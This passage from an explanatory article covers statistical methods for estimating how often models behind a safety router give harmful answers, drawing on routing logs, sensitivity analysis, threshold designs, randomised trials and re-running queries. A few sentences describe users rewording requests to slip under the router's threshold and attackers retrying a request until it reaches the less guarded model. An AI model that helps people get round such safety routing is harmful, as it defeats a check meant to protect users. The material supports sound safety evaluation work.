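Analysts can often spot failures of the other conditions in the weights or the weighted counts, but a missing cause doesn't show up in either. A very small propensity produces an enormous weight. If the propensities are wrong, the weighted counts of F's queries won't match the 980,000 ordinary and 20,000 risky queries in the traffic.

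The earlier example with severe and mild risky queries shows how bad this can be. If the analyst can see only that 90% of risky queries went to F, weighting gives estimates of 1,540 per million for D and 1,354 for F, the same as averaging over the two broad categories did. D's estimate has a standard error of 81, so it is about 18 standard errors below the true value. The gap of 186 between the models has a standard error of about 240, so the analyst would report no clear difference even though D is 2.3 times as harmful.

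The weighted counts still match the traffic, and the effective sample sizes are the same as before. A doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, because both of its models can fit the recorded data perfectly and still leave out severity. More data would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Language models do have one advantage over hospital patients here. A patient's unrecorded frailty affects survival whatever the medical notes contain, but a language model's reply depends only on the input it receives and on chance. Jin and Syrgkanis build this into their assumptions for single exchanges: given the input and the model, the user's hidden characteristics don't affect the text. If X holds the complete input and the grader judges only the text, a fact about the user that never enters the input can't confound the comparison. (A cascade is an exception, because its router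 reacts to the answer itself.)

The log often lacks part of the input, such as the stored memory that Fable 5 and its classifiers both read. Suppose the memory shows that a user has been working on a particular pathogen. This could lead the classifiers to send an innocent-looking question to the fallback, and it could also make a harmful answer more likely. An evaluator who received only the message couldn't tell why the question was sent there.

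When the analyst reduces a complete input to a category or an embedding, information is lost and account flags matter again. If a company sends accounts with past violations to F, and those users write more skilful attacks than other people in the same category, F will look more harmful than it is. Usage limits like GPT-5's can have the same effect. Someone who rewords a forbidden request fifty times might use up the allowance, so that a mini model answers the most refined attempts.

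But a usage limit can also help an analyst compare the models. If two people send the same text and only one has reached the limit, different models answer for a reason unrelated to the text. An analyst who has the full text and the reason for each route can use such pairs.

Whether an output counts as harmful can also depend on the user. A grader might accept working attack code for a verified security tester and mark it as harmful for anyone else. Similarly, in Jin and Syrgkanis's setup, a person's unrecorded preferences affect both which model they choose and how they rate its output, so the log alone isn't enough to determine each model's value.

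The company can include account flags, limits and the router's score in X if it has kept them. Outside evaluators rarely can, and a researcher with a public set of conversations may have only the text. Frauen and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis in such cases to estimate how much an unrecorded cause could change the result.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis grew out of the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Some critics argued that an unknown trait might cause both. According to *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), Cornfield and colleagues responded in 1959 with one of the first methods for judging whether an unmeasured cause could explain such a link.

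Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, generalised the idea so that it needs only two numbers and puts no restrictions on what the hidden cause is. Let a be the largest factor by which any level of the hidden cause is more common among one model's queries than among the other's. Let b be the largest factor by which the hidden cause can multiply either model's harm rate. The hidden cause can then inflate the ratio of the two harm rates by at most

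a·b / (a + b − 1)

In the severe-and-mild example, F's logged rate on risky queries was 4.32% and D's was 2.8%, a ratio of 1.54. Severe queries make up 54.4% of F's risky queries and 10% of D's, so a is 5.4. They are 19 times as likely as mild ones to get a harmful answer from either model, so b is 19. The formula gives 4.4, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.54/4.4 = 0.35. In this example it is 0.4. Someone who knew how strongly severity affected routing and harm would have seen that F might not be more harmful than D, despite its higher logged rate.

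An evaluator who doesn't know a or b can calculate the E-value, the smallest strength at which a hidden cause could explain away the whole finding if a and b were equal. For an observed ratio R above 1, *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives it as

R + √(R(R − 1))

The E-value for the ratio of 1.54 is about 2.5. A safety classifier's score could easily be that strongly related to both route and harm, so the finding against F is weak. In the original running example, D has a harm rate of 10% on risky queries and F has 4%, a ratio of 2.5 with an E-value of 4.4. The hidden cause's links to route and harm don't have to be equally strong, though. A hidden cause that multiplies harm by 19 needs to be only 2.7 times as common among D's risky queries as among F's to erase the difference.

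It would also have to be more common among D's queries, which might happen if the classifier misses disguised attacks. If the router instead sends the worst cases to F, correcting for severity would strengthen the finding that F is safer.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) advises that this method works best for yes-or-no outcomes compared as ratios, so it suits harm rates within a category. For averages over all traffic, the book recommends working with the expected outcomes of treated and untreated cases. Let k be D's harm rate on the risky queries that went to F, divided by its rate on those it kept. In the severe-and-mild example, D's full-traffic total is 1,036 + 504k per million. Standard weighting assumes k = 1 and gives 1,540, while the true k is 3.9. Taking F's estimate of 1,354 as given, D would be the safer model only if k were below 0.63, which means D would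 have to do much better on the risky queries sent to F than on those D kept. This makes a false ranking unlikely for most safety routers, even though D's rate is very uncertain.

A third approach assumes a limit on the error in the weights. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) compares the odds of a route given the recorded information with its odds given both that information and what the outcome would be. The analyst assumes that the two differ by at most a factor of Λ, finds the lowest and highest estimates this allows, and resamples the data to account for sampling error.

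D's 56 harmful answers to risky queries count ten times each if nothing is hidden. With Λ = 2, each could count between 5.5 and 19 times, for a total of 308 to 1,064, which excludes the true number of 2,000. With Λ = 4, the range of 182 to 2,072 includes the true number but is too wide to be very informative. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice of Λ to the user's prior beliefs. A company could inform that choice by deliberately leaving its router's score out of the analysis and checking how far the estimate moves. An outside evaluator usually can't make this comparison.

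### A test on simulated routing logs

In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis directly tested these corrections on model choice. They checked the results on two benchmarks in which every model had attempted every prompt. The larger, SPROUT, has 44,241 prompts and 13 models.

They created an artificial log by keeping one model's result for each prompt. The chance of keeping a model was proportional to eᵃ, where a is that model's accuracy on the prompt. They then trained routers on the log, some with doubly robust estimates, for which they estimated the propensities and clipped them at the 5th and 95th percentiles. A router's utility is its accuracy minus a penalty λ for cost. These are averages over ten trials on SPROUT:

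| Training method | Utility, cost ignored (λ = 0) | Utility, λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for selection | 66.9 | 54.1 |
| Outcome model for each language model | 83.3 | 63.2 |
| Outcome model from similar prompts | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| Outcome model from a neural network | 83.5 | 48.9 |
| Regression on doubly robust estimates | 83.5 | 63.6 |
| Router trained directly on doubly robust estimates | 85.0 | 65.5 |
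| All outcomes known | 86.0 | 67.0 |

When cost was ignored, the corrected methods closed between 86% and 95% of the gap between the uncorrected router and the one trained on every outcome. Results varied more at higher costs, and from λ = 300 upwards the neural-network version did worse than no correction.

The results are weaker evidence for weighting than the large gap suggests. When cost was ignored, the plain outcome models, which use no weights, came within 0.2 points of regression on doubly robust estimates. The uncorrected method also predicts each model's accuracy from the prompt, so selection bias alone may not explain its 16-point disadvantage against the plain outcome models. Differences in how the models were fitted could account for part of it.

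The artificial log is also much easier to reweight than a safety router's. If accuracy lies between 0 and 1, each of the 13 models had roughly a 3% to 18% chance of selection on every prompt, and no exact weight would exceed 34. In the running example, the router is 90 times as likely to send F a risky query as an ordinary one, and the largest weight is 100. A log from a router with a fixed cut-off would be even harder to reweight.

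A more serious problem is that the simulation chose models by their actual accuracy on each prompt, which is the outcome itself. Ignorability fails because X is only an embedding of the prompt, which can't fully predict whether a particular model will get it right. The log therefore contains too many correct answers, even among similar prompts. Suppose all 13 models are right half the time on some group of similar prompts, independently of one another. A correct model is about two and a half times as likely as an incorrect one to be logged, so each model's logged accuracy would be about 72%, an error that weights based on the embedding can't remove.

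The routers may have done well anyway because this bias raises every model's apparent accuracy in a similar way. That mostly preserves the models' ranking, which is enough for choosing between them. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a harm rate is 0.1% or 0.3% also needs an accurate estimate of the rate itself. The experiment measured how well the trained routers chose, not the error in each model's estimated accuracy, and correct answers are far more common than harmful ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that routing logs can help a company choose between models, but weak evidence that a company can use them to recover a rare harm rate.

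### Later work on routing

*Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies doubly robust methods to a different part of the problem, combining a few expert judgements with many cheaper preference ratings. The "treatment" is the way an answer was evaluated, not the model that wrote it, so the method corrects bias in the labels but not in the routing.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, study a setting closer to this one. Several agents answer a prompt, a router delivers one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Because the researchers control the router, they know its probabilities exactly and can use weighting to estimate what each agent adds without generating more text. Their router makes a share ε of its choices uniformly at random among K agents, so no weight can exceed K/ε. They use the estimates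 to train agents on school mathematics problems, where noise slows learning rather than hiding a danger. Perhaps few deployed routers offer such probabilities. The router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, samples models at random during training but always takes its top choice in use.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, used real logs, although they studied whether an LLM health coach should use tools and how it should word its replies. They reconstructed the propensities, capped the weights at 50 and compared four policies. Seven students rated 280 of the coach's turns. In the running example, that cap with self-normalised weights would put F's harm rate at 0.205% instead of 0.129%.

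Always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. It scored below never using a tool on both task outcomes and satisfaction, and ranked first only when the total weighted these two scores differently depending on the user's health literacy. The average also hid a likely disadvantage for users with low health literacy and high confidence, for whom always using a tool lowered both scores. A corrected harm rate can also hide differences between groups, so an evaluator with enough data should calculate it separately for the users most at risk.

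Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and don't claim to measure a policy's value over whole conversations. Over many turns, the weights multiply. *The Replay Gap* (2026) also warns that methods that weight the text itself have to handle responses the logged model would almost never have written.

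## When the router never sends some queries to a model

Reweighting needs overlap, meaning that every kind of query has some chance of reaching each model. Most safety routers rule this out by applying a fixed threshold. *ComplianceGate* (2026), for example, describes a router for regulated industries that applies a threshold to its classifier's confidence, 80% by default. Below that threshold, the router treats the query as complex and as containing personal data, and keeps it on local servers.

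Suppose the router in the running example becomes a fixed rule that diverts the same 27,800 queries, 18,000 of them risky. Every count in the log stays the same. But the chance that a diverted query reaches D is now zero, so no weight can make up for the missing answers. Predicting the missing outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) point out in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that a prediction model trained where the log has data is valid elsewhere only if it extrapolates correctly, which we can't check from the log.

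An analyst could leave out the router's score and weight by broad risk category, as before. Overlap then appears to hold, but the analyst has to assume that the score doesn't help predict harm within a category. Including the score removes the need for that assumption but makes overlap fail.

### Bounds on the missing outcomes

D gave 1,170 harmful answers to the queries the router sent it. With the diverted queries included, its total would still be 1,170 if it answered all of them safely, and 28,970 if it answered all of them harmfully. D's rate of harmful answers over all traffic therefore lies between 0.117% and 2.90%.

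Statisticians call these Manski bounds. Their width equals the share of queries the model did not answer, which is 2.78 percentage points here. A longer log doesn't narrow the bounds. F's bounds are much wider, from 0.07% to 97.3%, because F answered so few queries. The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the log which model is safer.

The bounds are also wide for small changes to the router. Suppose the router's score runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.6. Near the threshold, one query in five is risky, so D answers 2.08% of those queries harmfully and F 0.84%. The company considers raising the threshold slightly, which would return 2,000 queries to D. From the log, the company can tell that F answered about 17 of them harmfully, but D's number could be anything from 0 to 2,000. The new system rate would be between 0.188% and 0.388%, a range of 0.2 percentage points, which is larger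 than the current system rate of 0.190%.

Malmir and colleagues derive a rule for such cases in Meta's advertising system. With enough data, the only remaining error in their estimates comes from the share of a new policy's traffic that the log covers poorly or not at all. If that share is large, they recommend a live A/B test, which randomly splits traffic between two versions. Even 0.2% of traffic counts as large when harm is rare.

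*DOLCE* (2025) describes another response to missing overlap, which is to replace the original question with one that an analyst can answer from the log. For example, the analyst can ask what would happen if the odds of each route rose by some factor. This works for a router that chooses at random, but it can't help with one that uses a fixed threshold, because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by any factor.

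Analysts can narrow the bounds by making assumptions about the missing outcomes. Khan and colleagues mainly assume smoothness, which limits how fast the average outcome can change as queries become less alike. This limit applies to the average because individual answers can differ sharply even for near-identical queries. The table is based on the assumption that the scores of diverted queries are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.

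| Assumption | Lowest full-traffic rate for D | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117% | 2.90% |
| D's harm rate never falls as the score rises | 0.175% | 2.90% |
| On diverted queries, F is no more harmful than D on average | 0.190% | 2.90% |
| D's harm rate changes by at most 5 points per 0.1 of score | 0.120% | 0.45% |
| Both of the last two | 0.190% | 0.45% |

Most of the narrowing of the range here comes from the smoothness assumption, and the result depends on the limit chosen. Allowing 10 points per 0.1 of score instead of 5 raises the upper end to 0.73%. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several limits to see how much the conclusion depends on them. An analyst can roughly estimate a sensible limit from how steeply D's harm rate rises just below the threshold, although the rate could rise faster above it.

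### Assuming that the fallback is no worse

The assumption about F raises the lower end because F gave 725 harmful answers to the diverted queries. If D would have given at least as many, its total over all traffic would be at least 1,895, or 0.190%, which is the current system's rate. The assumption only has to hold on average, so F can be worse than D on some queries.

If F is assumed to be safer than D on the diverted queries, then switching the router off would not make the product safer. This argument can't prove the assumption itself. The best evidence for the assumption is a test of both models on the kind of query that the router diverts. A company's description of its fallback as safer is weaker evidence, and a good average across many topics can hide a bad result on the diverted ones.

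OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how quickly the assumption can become false. On difficult conversations about mental health, GPT-5's fast model of August 2025 avoided an unsafe answer 25.1% of the time and the reasoning model 46.6%. The reasoning model was therefore the safer of the two on this test when ChatGPT began switching some sensitive conversations to it in September. By October 3, a new version of the fast model scored 94.4%. Diverting those conversations to the same reasoning model would then have raised the failure rate from 5.6% to 53.4%. (ChatGPT could also divert them to a version of GPT-5 meant for such cases, which this comparison leaves out.)

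The ranking also varied by topic. On jailbreaks, the reasoning model avoided an unsafe answer 97.4% of the time and the October fast model 85.0%. An evaluator who justified the assumption with jailbreak results would have been wrong about mental health.

A fallback model can also do worse than its test scores suggest when it takes over a conversation. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) cites performance swings of 4 to 13 percentage points when a model continues a conversation another model began. Those figures measure performance, not harm, but they are a reason to test the fallback on conversations started by other models as well as on fresh prompts.

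### Comparing queries just above and just below the threshold

A query that scores 0.599 is probably almost as risky as one that scores 0.601, but D answers the first and F answers the second. The regression discontinuity design relies on this similarity to compare the models. The analyst fits a line to the harm rate on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold. Comparing the models' average harm rates would be misleading because higher-scoring queries tend to be riskier.

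In the example, the harm rate drops from 2.08% to 0.84% at the threshold, so diversion prevents 1.24 harmful answers per 100 queries there. Across all diverted queries, it prevents 3.9 per 100. An analyst who applied the threshold figure to all 27,800 diverted queries would conclude that the router prevents about 345 harmful answers a month, when the correct figure is 1,085.

The company can still use the local figure to decide whether to move the threshold, but not whether to keep the router. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) interprets the figure as the effect of a small change in the threshold. If the company went back to sending D the 2,000 queries nearest the threshold, it should expect about 25 more harmful answers a month. This estimate is far more informative than the earlier range.

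Facebook's automated moderation has a similar structure. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied a classifier that scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one, with a warning to the commenter. The data covered 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million adult US users from June to August 2022.

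For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold, then counted the user's later comments and how many of them Facebook hid or deleted. They gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold. Among users with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments and posts over the next seven days by 4.6, compared with an average of 13 for users just below the threshold. It reduced the number that Facebook later hid or deleted by 0.117 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.151), compared with an average of 0.23. After 28 days, the reduction in rule-breaking was still clear, at 0.192 (0.092 to 0.291), but the effect on the total number of comments was not. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on either.

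The score didn't fully determine what happened to a comment. Facebook could remove a low-scoring comment after users reported it, and other systems could protect a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. Routed systems need this correction too, because users switch models by hand and earlier messages can determine the route. If crossing the threshold raises the chance of reaching F by 80 percentage points and lowers the harm rate by 0.99 points, then diversion lowers the harm rate by 0.99/0.8, or 1.24 points, for the queries whose route depends on the threshold.

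Even with 412 million comments, the seven-day estimate for first-time offenders used only about 162,000 users, because few comments score near the threshold. The estimate also compares deletion with hiding, since Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say deletion might have a larger effect compared with doing nothing. Similarly, in a product with three models and two thresholds, a comparison at each threshold covers only the two models on either side of it.

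The design fails if people can control their scores precisely. Someone who rewords a request until the router stops diverting it will often end up just below the threshold. Such users are more determined than most others whose queries score there, so D would look more harmful than it is. A pile-up of queries just below the threshold would be a warning sign. According to *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026), ordinary, imprecise attempts to influence the score are not a problem.

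Randomness in the score can help. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that known measurement error in a score can act as random assignment near a threshold. If the threshold is 0.60 and a classifier gives the same query 0.58 on one run and 0.62 on another, chance sometimes decides which model answers. The company could estimate this noise by scoring the same queries repeatedly. A classifier that always gives the same input the same score has no such randomness.

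### How a threshold changes behaviour

A router can also change what people ask. Imai and colleagues illustrate this kind of effect with a scholarship experiment in Malawi. Pupils in one group could win about $10 if they scored in the top 15% on an exam in June 2015, while a control group had no such offer. A regression discontinuity estimate based on test scores from the following March suggested that receiving the award helped pupils near the threshold. But having the threshold at all had a negative effect more than twice as large, perhaps because the demanding target discouraged pupils, so the scheme's overall effect was negative.

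In a routed product, users on both sides of the threshold know about the same router, so comparing them can't show how the router changes everyone's behaviour.

Evidence from social media suggests that people's response to an intervention depends on whether they notice it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 100,000 users each. Making offensive content less visible did not significantly change how often people visited or what they posted, including how much offensive content they created. Hiding comments on Facebook had similarly little effect, but deleting them and warning the author reduced later violations. Claude's apps tell users when a classifier switches the model, so their router seems more likely to change users' behaviour than one that switches models without telling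 them.

### Sending a few diverted queries back

A company controls its own router, so it can restore overlap. Suppose it randomly chooses 1% of the queries that would go to F, or 278 a month, and sends them to D instead. D would answer about 18 of them harmfully, while F would have answered about 7 harmfully, so the experiment causes about 11 extra harmful answers a month.

The experiment gives the company an estimate of D's harm rate on diverted queries: 6.5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Each of the 278 queries represents 100 diverted queries, so D's estimated full-traffic rate is 0.298%, with a standard error of about 0.04 points. Without the experiment, the company could use the log only to bound that rate between 0.117% and 2.90%. The experiment also makes the comparison with F on diverted queries informative, since the difference of 3.9 points is about 2.6 standard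 errors.

Randomising in the other direction should reduce harm. If the company sends F a random 1% of the queries that D would normally answer, F gives about 6 harmful answers to those 9,722 queries, compared with about 12 from D. The company can then estimate F's full-traffic rate, 0.129%, with a standard error of about 0.024 percentage points. The drawback is either higher spending or lower-quality answers.

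The company could limit the experiment to queries near the threshold, which statisticians call a tie-breaker design. Returning 278 of those queries to D would add between three and four harmful answers, because the models differ less near the threshold. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives an early example, in which officials targeted compulsory re-employment services at unemployed people with a high predicted risk of staying out of work. Places were limited, so officials could choose at random among people at the cut-off.

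In *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, Owen and Varian (2018) calculated how much precision such randomisation adds. They assumed that half the subjects receive the treatment, that scores are evenly spread, and that the outcome changes linearly with the score in each group. Randomising the middle third of subjects then makes the estimate about 1.6 times as efficient as regression discontinuity. Randomising everyone makes it four times as efficient, so a full trial needs only a quarter as many subjects for the same precision. If the scores follow a bell curve, a full trial is 2.75 times as efficient.

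A safety router diverts far fewer than half of its queries, so those exact figures don't apply to it. Owen and Varian also considered experiments away from the middle of the score range, and found that randomising only the second-highest tenth of subjects reduced the variance of the most important estimate to about 60% of what a comparable regression discontinuity design would give. This suggests that a company could learn a lot by randomising queries with moderately high scores, without randomising those with the highest scores.

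The company would still know nothing about how D answers the queries it excluded. If it never sent D the 1,000 most dangerous queries, D's unsafe answers to them could number anywhere from none to all 1,000. That would add 0.1 percentage points of uncertainty to D's rate across all traffic, more than twice the standard error from randomising the other queries.

Changes to a router sometimes create a rough, unplanned experiment. For example, Anthropic staggered its August 2026 update to Fable 5's router across platforms. A query that the old version diverted and the new one let through could therefore reach a different model depending on where the customer bought access. But customers of different platforms may ask different questions, so comparing platforms would be weaker than a randomized experiment.

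### When randomising is acceptable

The number of expected harms is not enough to decide whether an experiment is ethical. Learning whether a safety router works might justify eleven extra rude replies, but not eleven extra answers that help someone build a weapon. The people harmed may also never have used the product or had a chance to object.

Meta has an established practice of this kind, called integrity holdouts. It leaves a small share of rule-breaking content up for as long as seven days to measure the effect of enforcement. It never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation. A router following a similar rule could randomise its handling of insults but not of requests about biological weapons. Delayed removal works less well for a chatbot's answer than for a social media post, because the user will already have read the answer.

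Attackers could also exploit random exceptions, an objection that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise to experiments on moderation. If each diverted message has a 1% chance of reaching D, someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer from D. Assigning the route by user would prevent this unless the attacker opened more accounts. But it would also give the few users assigned to D unrestricted access to it for the whole experiment.

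Consent is a further difficulty. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in A/B tests on social media rarely know about the tests and have no formal protection as research subjects. It describes the risk as usually minimal but says researchers should take the lack of consent into account on sensitive topics. Mental-health crises are clearly a sensitive topic, and changing which model responds to someone in crisis could matter far more than changing the wording of an advertisement.

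Some resistance to experiments may be inconsistent. The same overview describes the "A/B illusion", in which people object to a randomised comparison of two policies even though they would accept either policy for everyone. Mazar and colleagues concluded that this aversion to experiments was neither generalisable nor robust, but Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that Mazar's own direct replication had reproduced it.

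The illusion concerns two unobjectionable options, so the argument for experimenting is weaker if a company already believes that D is more dangerous on diverted queries. It is stronger when the experiment compares two plausible fallback models, or sends D only the queries that the classifier probably flagged by mistake. The company can also generate and grade D's answers without showing them to users, so live experiments are easiest to justify for studying how users react to them.

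### Testing the router on against the router off

A trial can also measure the whole router directly. One group of queries goes through the router as usual, and D answers everything in the other group. In the example, the harm rates are 0.190% and 0.298%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 · (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

graded queries when harm is rare, where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. This gives about 32,000 queries per group, and turning the router off for one group causes about 35 extra harmful answers. If harm is 100 times rarer in both groups, each needs about 3.2 million.

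The company can grade fewer queries by running the classifier in both groups and grading only the queries it flags. The router doesn't change which model answers the others, so they mostly add noise. On flagged queries the harm rates are 6.5% for D and 2.6% for F, so about 445 from each group are enough. If harm is 100 times rarer, the number rises to about 47,000 per group, and filling both groups would take more than three months at 27,800 flagged queries a month. This method also misses any effect the router has on messages the classifier doesn't flag, such as disguised requests.

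The relevant conversations can be very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 32,000 messages would include about three from the psychosis and mania category. If a model answered a tenth of the messages in that category badly, detecting an improvement that halved the failures would require about 4.7 million randomly sampled messages per group.

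The sample size also depends on what the company randomises.

| Unit | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Gives the most separate assignments, and isolates the effect of one diversion | An earlier answer can affect later ones, and users can retry until they get the other model |
| Conversation | Keeps one setting throughout, so the trial can measure harm that builds up over many messages | Users can start a new conversation, and their behaviour carries over |
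| User | Captures changes in what people ask, and most resembles a real launch | Gives the fewest separate assignments, and concentrates any risk on the same people |

Message-level trials can also unintentionally measure the effect of switching models mid-conversation. If the setting changes at random from one message to the next, D will often continue a conversation that F began, which may change how D performs. Sticky routing on Anthropic's API is another problem, so the trial would need to switch it off or randomise only the first flagged message.

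When users are the unit, messages from the same user are not independent, because someone who gets one harmful answer is more likely to get another. If each user sends m queries and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 queries per user and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 62,000 queries from 3,100 users instead of 32,000 independent queries.

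User-level randomisation is usually the best choice for deciding whether to keep a router, because only giving all of a user's requests the same treatment captures how the router changes what that person asks. Conversation-level randomisation is a reasonable compromise if the company is mainly worried about harm within a single conversation. Message-level randomisation is best kept for products that treat every message as a separate request.

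### OpenAI's live tests of GPT-5.1

These measurements are hard even for a company with as many users as OpenAI. Before launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI ran A/B tests to measure how often the new models gave undesired responses in sensitive situations. When it published the results in November 2025, it warned that they had "wide error bars" because such responses were extremely rare and the tests relatively small.

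The table compares each new model with the version it replaced. Scores on the hard test prompts are the share of answers that were not unsafe, with the old model first.

| Topic | Model | Live A/B test | Hard test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | Slightly better, low confidence | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Mental health | Thinking | Slightly better, low confidence | 46.6% → 68.4% |
| Emotional reliance | Instant | Worse, low confidence | 98.6% → 94.5% |
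| Emotional reliance | Thinking | Better, high confidence | 81.2% → 78.5% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Instant | No change, low confidence | 89.3% → 90.9% (intent), 94.3% → 95.0% (instructions) |
| Self-harm and suicide | Thinking | Better, low confidence | 95.9% → 95.8% (intent), 97.9% → 95.0% (instructions) |

Only one of the six live results had high statistical confidence, and it was in the opposite direction from the result on the test prompts. The live result for Instant on mental health also conflicted with the test result. The live and test results could both be correct, because the test conversations are typically very long and begin with undesired behaviour by earlier models. A model could get worse at recovering from such conversations while improving on ordinary messages.

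OpenAI gave no harm rates, sample sizes or uncertainty intervals for the live tests, so outsiders can't tell how large a deterioration the tests could have missed. It also didn't say whether it randomised by message, conversation or user. The tests compared versions of the same kind of model, while GPT-5.1 Auto continued to route queries between Instant and Thinking. They can help decide whether to replace the old Thinking model with the new one, but they can't show whether Thinking is safer than Instant.

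OpenAI planned to keep measuring after the launch, both to get more precise results and to decide whether further protection was necessary, such as routing to specific safer models. More traffic would improve precision, but once the old version is gone, a comparison between dates can also reflect changes in what users ask. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping a small random group on the old version, provided it had no strong reason to think that version was more dangerous.

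OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports another disagreement between live and prepared tests. The new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in both the standard test and a newer one that simulates extended conversations. In live experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses about self-harm and said it would investigate the difference.

The live result is reassuring only if the experiment was large enough to detect an increase in bad answers. In a hypothetical test with 30,000 messages per group, about 15 in each group would show signs of suicidal thoughts, based on OpenAI's 2025 estimate. If the old model answered 10% of those badly and the new one 20%, we would expect 1.5 and 3 bad answers, and the test would usually find no significant difference.

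## Running the same query through every model

Reweighting, bounds and live trials come from fields where nobody can repeat a case. A doctor, for example, can't undo a treatment to see how the same patient would have responded to a different one. But a company can re-run a recorded query by giving it to a model that didn't originally answer it. If that works, the company can observe the outcomes missing from its log, and much of the statistics in the last two sections seems unnecessary.

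In the running example, the company sends the 27,800 diverted queries to the default model, D, and shows the new answers only to a grader. D answers about 1,810 of them harmfully. Adding the 1,170 harmful answers already in D's log gives 2,980 per million queries, or 0.298%, which is D's true rate over all traffic. This works even with a fixed threshold, where the log alone gave only wide bounds on D's rate.

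Re-running also corrects for causes that nobody recorded. When the risky queries included both severe and mild ones, weighting by broad category put D's rate at 0.154%, about half the true figure. A re-run gives D the same 9,800 severe and 8,200 mild queries that the fallback model, F, received, and the analyst doesn't need to know which are which. D answers about 1,944 of them harmfully. Adding the 56 harmful answers in D's own log gives the correct total of 2,000 for risky queries.

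The company can re-run a sample instead of every query. Running D on a random 2,000 of the diverted queries would give its full-traffic rate with a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points, less than half that of the live experiment in the previous section. F's rate needs a larger sample, because F has not answered 97% of the traffic and would rarely answer it harmfully. Running F on 50,000 of D's queries would give a standard error of about 0.01 points on a rate of 0.129%.

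Landesberg and Narayan observe that off-policy evaluation normally assumes nobody can run the new policy, whereas generating text costs little compared with grading it. When they ranked five ways of generating answers, they ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average using fresh answers, compared with 38% using self-normalised weights on logged answers. Adding the logged data to the fresh answers didn't improve the ranking. They weighted whole responses, so the gap probably overstates what a company would gain by generating fresh answers instead of weighting logged ones by route.

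Re-running is the better method for a single question with a complete record. Weighting is still useful if the company has retired the model or deleted the text, or if the outcome depends on what the user does next.

### What a re-run has to reproduce

The model has to receive everything it would have received in live use, including the system prompt (the standing instructions from the company or developer), the tools, and the whole history with any files, search results and stored memory. If the re-run leaves out the stored memory, for instance, D may give a harmless general answer to a question it would have answered dangerously in context, making its measured harm rate too low.

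The company can check for such gaps by re-running F on the queries that F already answered. The log contains 725 harmful answers to those queries. Chance alone would typically change this count by 40 or fewer, so a second count of 500 would mean that the re-run differs from live use in some way that affects harm.

Outside evaluators face a further problem with Claude Fable 5, because its classifiers also screen their re-runs. They can run the fallback model on queries that the default model answered, but they can't run the default model on most of the queries that the router diverts.

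The company also needs permission to reuse the text, which can bring selection bias back. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees, Enterprise customers, API and Codex traffic, and conversations with attached files. In a 2026 pilot that analysed Claude conversations for outside researchers, Anthropic similarly excluded data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, and included coding sessions only from consumers who had opted in to model improvement.

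Users who opt out may send different queries from those who don't. Suppose 30% of the queries in the running example come from users who opted out, and risky queries are twice as common among those queries as among the rest. Then about 1.5% of the remaining queries are risky, compared with 2% overall. A perfect re-run on the remaining queries would put D's rate at 0.252%, about 15% too low.

### OpenAI's forecasts from past conversations

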